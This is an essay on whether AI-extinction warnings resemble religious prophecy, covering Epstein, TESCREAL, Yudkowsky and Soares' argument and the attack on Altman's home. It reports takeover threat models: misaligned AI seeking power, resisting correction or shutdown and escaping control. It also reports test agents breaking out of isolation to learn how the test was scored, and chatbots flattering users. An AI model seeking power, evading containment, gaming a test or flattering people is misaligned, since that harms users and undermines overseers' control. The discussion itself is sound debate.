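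Hinton worries about how digital systems learn and whether people could control them, which has little to do with trillions of future people. Digital systems can share what they learn by copying it directly, so thousands of copies can each study something different and all end up knowing all of it. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Hinton also expects AI agents to find that gaining control helps with whatever they have been told to do. He knows of hardly any cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His usual exception is a baby controlling its mother, and in 2025 he proposed trying to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

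Whether Hinton counts as a doomer depends on which of his estimates one uses. More than 50 percent clearly qualifies, but few people would call an event likely at 10 to 20 percent, even though those odds are alarming. Still, Hinton comes much closer than 80,000 Hours to the claim in Epstein's introduction, because his estimate is for extinction itself and covers a shorter period. He also fits poorly with Epstein's argument that warnings of doom serve the people who issue them, since he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

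### Doomers, accelerationists and TESCREAL

Epstein treats doomers and accelerationists as denominations of one faith. According to Religion News Service, his book also covers the TESCREAL ideologies, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres named in 2023. The acronym stands for seven beliefs and movements, in rough chronological order. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and to become, or create, minds very different from ours. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon and, in Yudkowsky's early formulation, want to help bring it about. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

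Torres defends the grouping mainly on historical grounds. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, and Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of eugenics run through the whole bundle. Torres also points to links between its thinkers and the AI companies. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, as did its early backers, and Torres calls it "essentially an EA company". Torres has been part of this world, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after leaving evangelical Christianity as a young person.

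This is good evidence of shared origins, especially Altman's remark, which is hard to dismiss as a critic's invention. It is weaker evidence of shared beliefs, since Yudkowsky helped inspire OpenAI but now wants the law to stop companies from doing what OpenAI was founded to do.

The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the label "is highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit the story. He blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the concept is still new, that more people are using it, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and so often racist. That reply defends the tone but doesn't answer the point about history. Hinton may be an example of what Lazar has in mind. He came to AI through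 decades of work on neural networks and an interest in how the brain learns, and he could have arrived at his fears even if none of the seven movements had existed.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the label more credit than Lazar does. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything but argue from shared assumptions. Both think that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would similarly notice that both sides take elections and free speech for granted. The acronym helps people outside Silicon Valley learn about such assumptions, which they need to know.

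Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting the rest. An effective altruist can be persuaded that AI is dangerous without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements. Brennan also denies that the fear of AI depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. People who fear AI generally expect it to become dangerous well before 2100. In Brennan's view, their dispute with Torres over whether AI or climate change deserves more attention is about facts, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

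That last claim goes too far, because 80,000 Hours lists its concern for future generations among the biggest influences on its ranking. Brennan isn't quite consistent about Andreessen either. In the essay he shares the assumption that the future will get very strange very quickly, but in the interview with Religion News Service he expects AI to change the world only about as much as the internet did. Much of the essay attacks Torres for opposing economic growth, which has no bearing on whether the label is accurate.

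Still, Brennan is right to separate the premises of a debate from the beliefs of the people in it, and the distinction counts against Epstein as well as Torres. Brennan's Republicans and Democrats share only the premises of their debate, not a creed as denominations do. Epstein's picture of two supremely confident sides may fit Andreessen and, at times, Yudkowsky, but it fits Hilton poorly, since he was open to the risk being 0.5 percent.

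### The arguments behind the estimates

In the introduction and the adapted passage, Epstein reports how likely some people think a catastrophe is, but he doesn't discuss their technical reasons. He comes closest in interviews. He mentioned "unaligned AI" to Hendrix, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, but he didn't discuss why this might happen or whether developers could prevent it. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he saw too little evidence that AI will transform everything. This objection is relevant because an AI too weak to transform society is probably too weak to take it over. But he was answering people who promise that AI will solve every problem, and he went on to class such talk as myth or religion without examining any forecast of what AI would be able to do. His public summaries of chapters 2 and 5 are about heaven, hell and surveillance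 in Detroit, though the chapters themselves may go further into the technical case.

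## Does resemblance to religion count against the case for AI risk?

The forecasts that Epstein calls tech hell depend on an argument about how developers build AI systems and what very capable systems would do. A reader who accepts every parallel he draws with Christianity still has to judge whether that argument is sound. Its strong form holds that extinction is nearly certain, but most AI safety researchers find weaker forms more plausible.

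### The argument in four steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strong form of the case for AI risk in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. They start from the fact that companies are trying to build superintelligence. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, quotes two executives from the summer of 2025. Sam Altman wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human-level intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". The reviewer, who agrees with about half of the book, guessed that the companies would fall short and build systems that were superhuman in only some respects.

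Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers can't reliably choose what such a system will want. As the writer Jakub Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, engineers arrange billions of numbers and let an optimization process adjust them until the system performs well, but nobody can read those numbers and tell how it will behave. "Want" here describes behavior, not feelings. A chess program wants to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and lays traps, and training a system to succeed at harder tasks should give it wants of the same kind. Those wants may not be the ones its developers intended, just as evolution favored people who survived and reproduced, but those people ended up craving ice cream.

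Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could stop evolution, test the results and change course. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier adds that developers train today's models on human writing, and that when these models have gone wrong, their motives have not been very alien. Chatbots, for example, flatter people because flattery keeps them coming back.

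In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The independent evaluator METR found in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. The incident is good evidence that training can produce behavior the developers didn't intend. It doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, or that they wanted power for any purpose beyond the test.

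The next step, and the one that worries 80,000 Hours, is that a capable system with the wrong goals would seek power. It would also resist correction, since it can't achieve its goals if people switch it off or give it new ones. It wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. The Argument's reviewer mentions projects that would kill everyone as a side effect, such as using up the oxygen in the atmosphere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less confident of doom than the book is. He is unsure whether an AI's goals will in practice be independent of its abilities, or "orthogonal" to them. If they are, a brilliant system could have any goal, but otherwise better understanding might bring better values.

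The Argument also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their premise that nobody can build a superintelligence that honestly answers questions but has no long-term goals. Even if such a machine is possible, companies may not stop there, because they are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently.

Finally, the system might succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The Argument's reviewer, a parent, prefers the example of five-year-olds who plot to outwit an adult but don't know enough to see what will give them away. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI would have to steal a copy of itself, get into laboratories, run experiments that take time and perhaps defeat other AI systems, and people can make each of these steps harder.

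Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and other safety researchers is about whether humanity would get a second chance. He and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one able to kill everyone. Collier points out that this assumes a sudden jump in ability, which their book discusses in only two sentences of its introduction. If AI improves without such a jump, even quickly, developers can learn from the failures of each generation. She says that most people working on the problem expect this, and that it is why they work on it. Many of them still think that AI could take over the world, and some think it could cause extinction.

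Yudkowsky has responded that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. Collier disagrees, and she seems right that his near-certainty depends on one, because it is hard to justify if people will have several chances to notice trouble and stop. The more moderate claim that the risk is serious doesn't need a jump.

### Does the resemblance make the warnings false?

Each of these objections gives a reason why a particular step in the argument could fail, and none of them has anything to do with religion. Anyone who thinks the resemblance to religion is a further objection has to explain what it adds.

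Some critics come close to saying that the resemblance to religion shows the warnings are false. That would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) finds six elements in most stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. He finds all six in talk about AI. He concludes from these similarities that policymakers need not worry as much about the warnings, and he is more interested in them as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

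Thelot does not quite say that the warnings are false, but policymakers could safely give them less attention only if they were probably false or exaggerated. As an example of rescue in secular versions of the story, he gives scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. But if astronomers did find an asteroid heading for Earth, their warning would fit most of her pattern and still be correct.

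He also builds the AI story from the views of people who disagree with each other, taking the utopia mostly from optimists and the extinction from doomers. He writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect paradise to follow extinction.

Epstein sometimes explains beliefs by their origins too. In the passage adapted from his book, he writes that computing culture "repeatedly recycles the tropes of traditional religions" because people evolved these patterns to cope with anxieties about life, death and the future. But he doesn't conclude that the forecasts are false, and he has said he can't tell which of them will come true. His conclusions are mostly about power. He told the Center for Humane Technology that people have used religion to manipulate others by filling them with awe and then getting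 them to pay for a vision that "primarily serves the priesthood". He asked Hendrix's listeners to doubt tech the way they doubt some gods and religions.

Epstein mainly infers from the resemblance to religion that people should be cautious about motives and power. He moves toward a stronger inference when he tells the Center that viewing tech as a religion helps because people have "real tools for being skeptical of religion". Those tools include doubting whether a religion's claims are true, as well as whether its priests are honest.

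### How much should it lower the odds?

A resemblance to religion could make warnings about AI less credible without showing that they are false. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, argues that every past prediction of the world's imminent end has failed, so anyone who makes a new one should explain how it differs and why that makes it credible. The student thinks climate scientists can do this, because an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers, by contrast, have a history of disappointment. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, for example, began in 1981 with $850 million of government money and ended in 1992 having achieved little.

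This is a fair demand, but the record of failure is weaker evidence than it looks. The student admits that nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors will see only failures, however good the predictions were. The history of AI also now supports a different conclusion. Researchers in the 1960s and 1980s promised too much too soon, but recent progress has been fast and, as Collier notes, has followed fairly predictable trends.

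The student is 95 percent sure that the warnings parallel religious narratives, but is uncertain how much this should lower their credibility. That depends on how much more likely the warnings are to sound religious if the danger is not real. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that the danger is real, and thinks the warnings are half as likely to sound religious if it is, say 40 percent rather than 80 percent. In 1,000 cases, the danger is real in 100, and the warnings sound religious in 40 of those and in 720 of the other 900. Among the 760 cases where the warnings sound religious, the danger is real in 40, or about 5 percent.

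The same calculation is quicker with odds, which for a 10 percent probability are 1 to 9:

(1/9) × (1/2) = 1/18

Odds of 1 to 18 are a probability of 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent. Only the ratio of the 40 percent to the 80 percent affects the result. If warnings were a tenth as likely to sound religious when the danger was real as when it wasn't, the probability would fall to about 1 percent, which 80,000 Hours thinks would still deserve serious attention. If they were equally likely to sound religious in both cases, the probability would stay at 10 percent.

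People who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about this ratio. An accurate description of a machine that could kill everyone will sound apocalyptic, whoever gives it. If a real danger were certain to produce warnings that sound religious, the ratio could not be less than one, so the resemblance could not lower the probability that the danger is real. A skeptic can answer that people constantly invent apocalypses when there is no danger, and Thelot cites a list of more than 200. But that bears only on how often unreal dangers produce such talk, and the ratio also depends on how often real ones do.

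Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent partly because doomsday predictions usually fail has already taken that record into account. Lowering the estimate again because the case for AI risk resembles religion could count the same doubt twice.

"Sounding religious" is probably too vague to be worth much as evidence. Warnings about real dangers would speak of the end of the world far more often than they would rely on scripture or exempt believers from the disaster. A more useful test is whether a warning has the particular features that make prophecies unreliable.

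### Prophecy and risk assessment

Four questions matter most: whether the disaster is fated or conditional, whether the case for expecting it relies on authority or evidence, whether supporters revise that case, and who gains if people believe it. The answers differ between the people who want AI development stopped and the companies that warn of the danger while building AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares put a condition in their title. They propose an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence, which would make little sense if the end were fated. Yudkowsky has not always sounded so conditional. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, he called survival "unattainable", and Kraus reports that he told a *New York Times* columnist that the man had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. The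 companies are more hopeful about the outcome but often more fatalistic about the technology. According to The Argument, some of the people building superintelligence think it inevitable, and conclude that "it had better be them" who build it. (A condition doesn't rule out prophecy, either. In the Bible, Jonah warns Nineveh that it will be destroyed, and God spares the city when its people repent.)

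The people who want to stop AI development have published an argument that outsiders can examine and criticize, as the reviewers did. Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, advised readers to skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. A sect would not usually welcome that kind of review from one of its own. She also points out that the authors treat a disputed point as too obvious to defend when they say they could have ended a chapter after stating its conclusion. The AI companies ask people to take more on trust. Altman has written that the first step toward a good outcome is to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want, but The Argument's reviewer found no sign in his essay that OpenAI would do this before building superintelligence.

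Yudkowsky does worst on revising his views. Collier points out that in 2006 he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and he doubted for years that neural networks would amount to much. Neural networks then came to dominate the field, and he now cites their opacity as a reason to expect doom, a conclusion he had already reached. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". He has admitted his mistake about neural networks, though, and he once changed his mind about something much bigger, having founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence. Epstein writes in his digest of the book that it is "honorable to admit not knowing an answer". Ord's and Hilton's estimates of 10 percent, which came with wide ranges, meet that standard far better than a forecast of 99.5 percent. The Argument's reviewer says that the companies' executives had recently gone quiet about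 superintelligence without changing their research much.

The companies have much more to gain from being believed, because their warnings can help them raise money. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute to run, but a worldwide ban would leave them with no product. The Argument's reviewer doesn't think the companies are bluffing, and companies can be sincere even when they benefit from being believed.

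"Only we can save you" therefore fits the companies better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that nobody, including themselves, can make superintelligence safe with anything like present knowledge. But according to Collier, their institute regards the rest of the field as deluded about how doomed humanity is. People who claim to be almost alone in seeing the truth deserve some of the wariness that Epstein recommends, even if they don't ask for money or obedience.

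### Grand claims and grandiose ones

Epstein's hosts at the Center for Humane Technology were sympathetic to his comparison but worried that it made large claims too easy to dismiss. Daniel Barcay told him "it's hard to judge something as distorted just because it's grand". Barcay thought people use words like "God" and "heaven" because they lack better ones for powers they have never experienced, much as people once called a death from a preventable disease God's plan. He feared that such language would hide the need to design the technology well. After the interview, Aza Raskin said the conversation had felt "a little too dismissive of the raw capabilities" of the technology. He thought the right question was when a claim stops being grand and becomes grandiose.

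Epstein answered Barcay that present problems are being neglected, which doesn't address whether the grand claims are true. Earlier in the conversation he had conceded that the technology might prove powerful enough to justify everything, but asked how much of that was wishful thinking. He also offered a psychological explanation, drawn from Alice Miller's *The Drama of the Gifted Child*. Many technologists, he said, learned as children that their worth depended on being exceptional, so for them a chatbot can't just be useful but has to solve every problem.

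A need to feel important may well explain some of the promises made about AI. It could even explain some of the warnings, since believing that one's work might end the world is a way of believing that it matters. But identifying that need doesn't show which claims are exaggerated. Engineers who have it could still build something dangerous, and the way to find out whether they have done so is to examine what they built.

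### Bay Area parties and the attack on Altman's home

Epstein's reading has better support in how some people live with these beliefs. Ozy Brennan, who rejects the TESCREAL label, told Religion News Service about regularly attending Bay Area parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Brennan has friends who work at Anthropic and care deeply about the world going well, and knows other people who think Anthropic is part of the problem. In a community like this, someone who changes their mind about AI could lose friends or a job, which is a good reason to be careful about treating members' agreement as independent evidence. Still, the two sides keep inviting each other to parties despite their fundamental disagreement.

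The attack on Sam Altman's home is much more disturbing evidence. According to prosecutors, the suspect threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence on April 10, 2026, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards that he wanted to burn it down and kill everyone inside. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he was also carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. Nobody was hurt. In a podcast interview that January, the suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence.

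Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about AI, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned all violence and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

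His parents and lawyer have described him as mentally ill. In July the lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges.

If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction can contribute to violence, as fear for the soul sometimes has. The man's illness makes it hard to say how much the fear contributed, and we can learn little from one man's crime about the many thousands of people who share his fear and have not attacked anyone. The crime also doesn't show whether the fear is justified, because people have committed violence over both real and imaginary dangers. But it gives those who issue the warnings a reason to choose their words carefully, especially if they tell individuals they will almost certainly die.

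The attack also started an argument about who was to blame for the apocalyptic tone of the debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology figures, critics of the industry and law enforcement all called for less divisive language. Marc Andreessen, however, wrote on the day of the attack that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bore moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and he attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Epstein advises asking who benefits from a claim. Here too, Andreessen is a venture capitalist who wants AI developed quickly, and he benefits if the public sees AI's critics as a cult.
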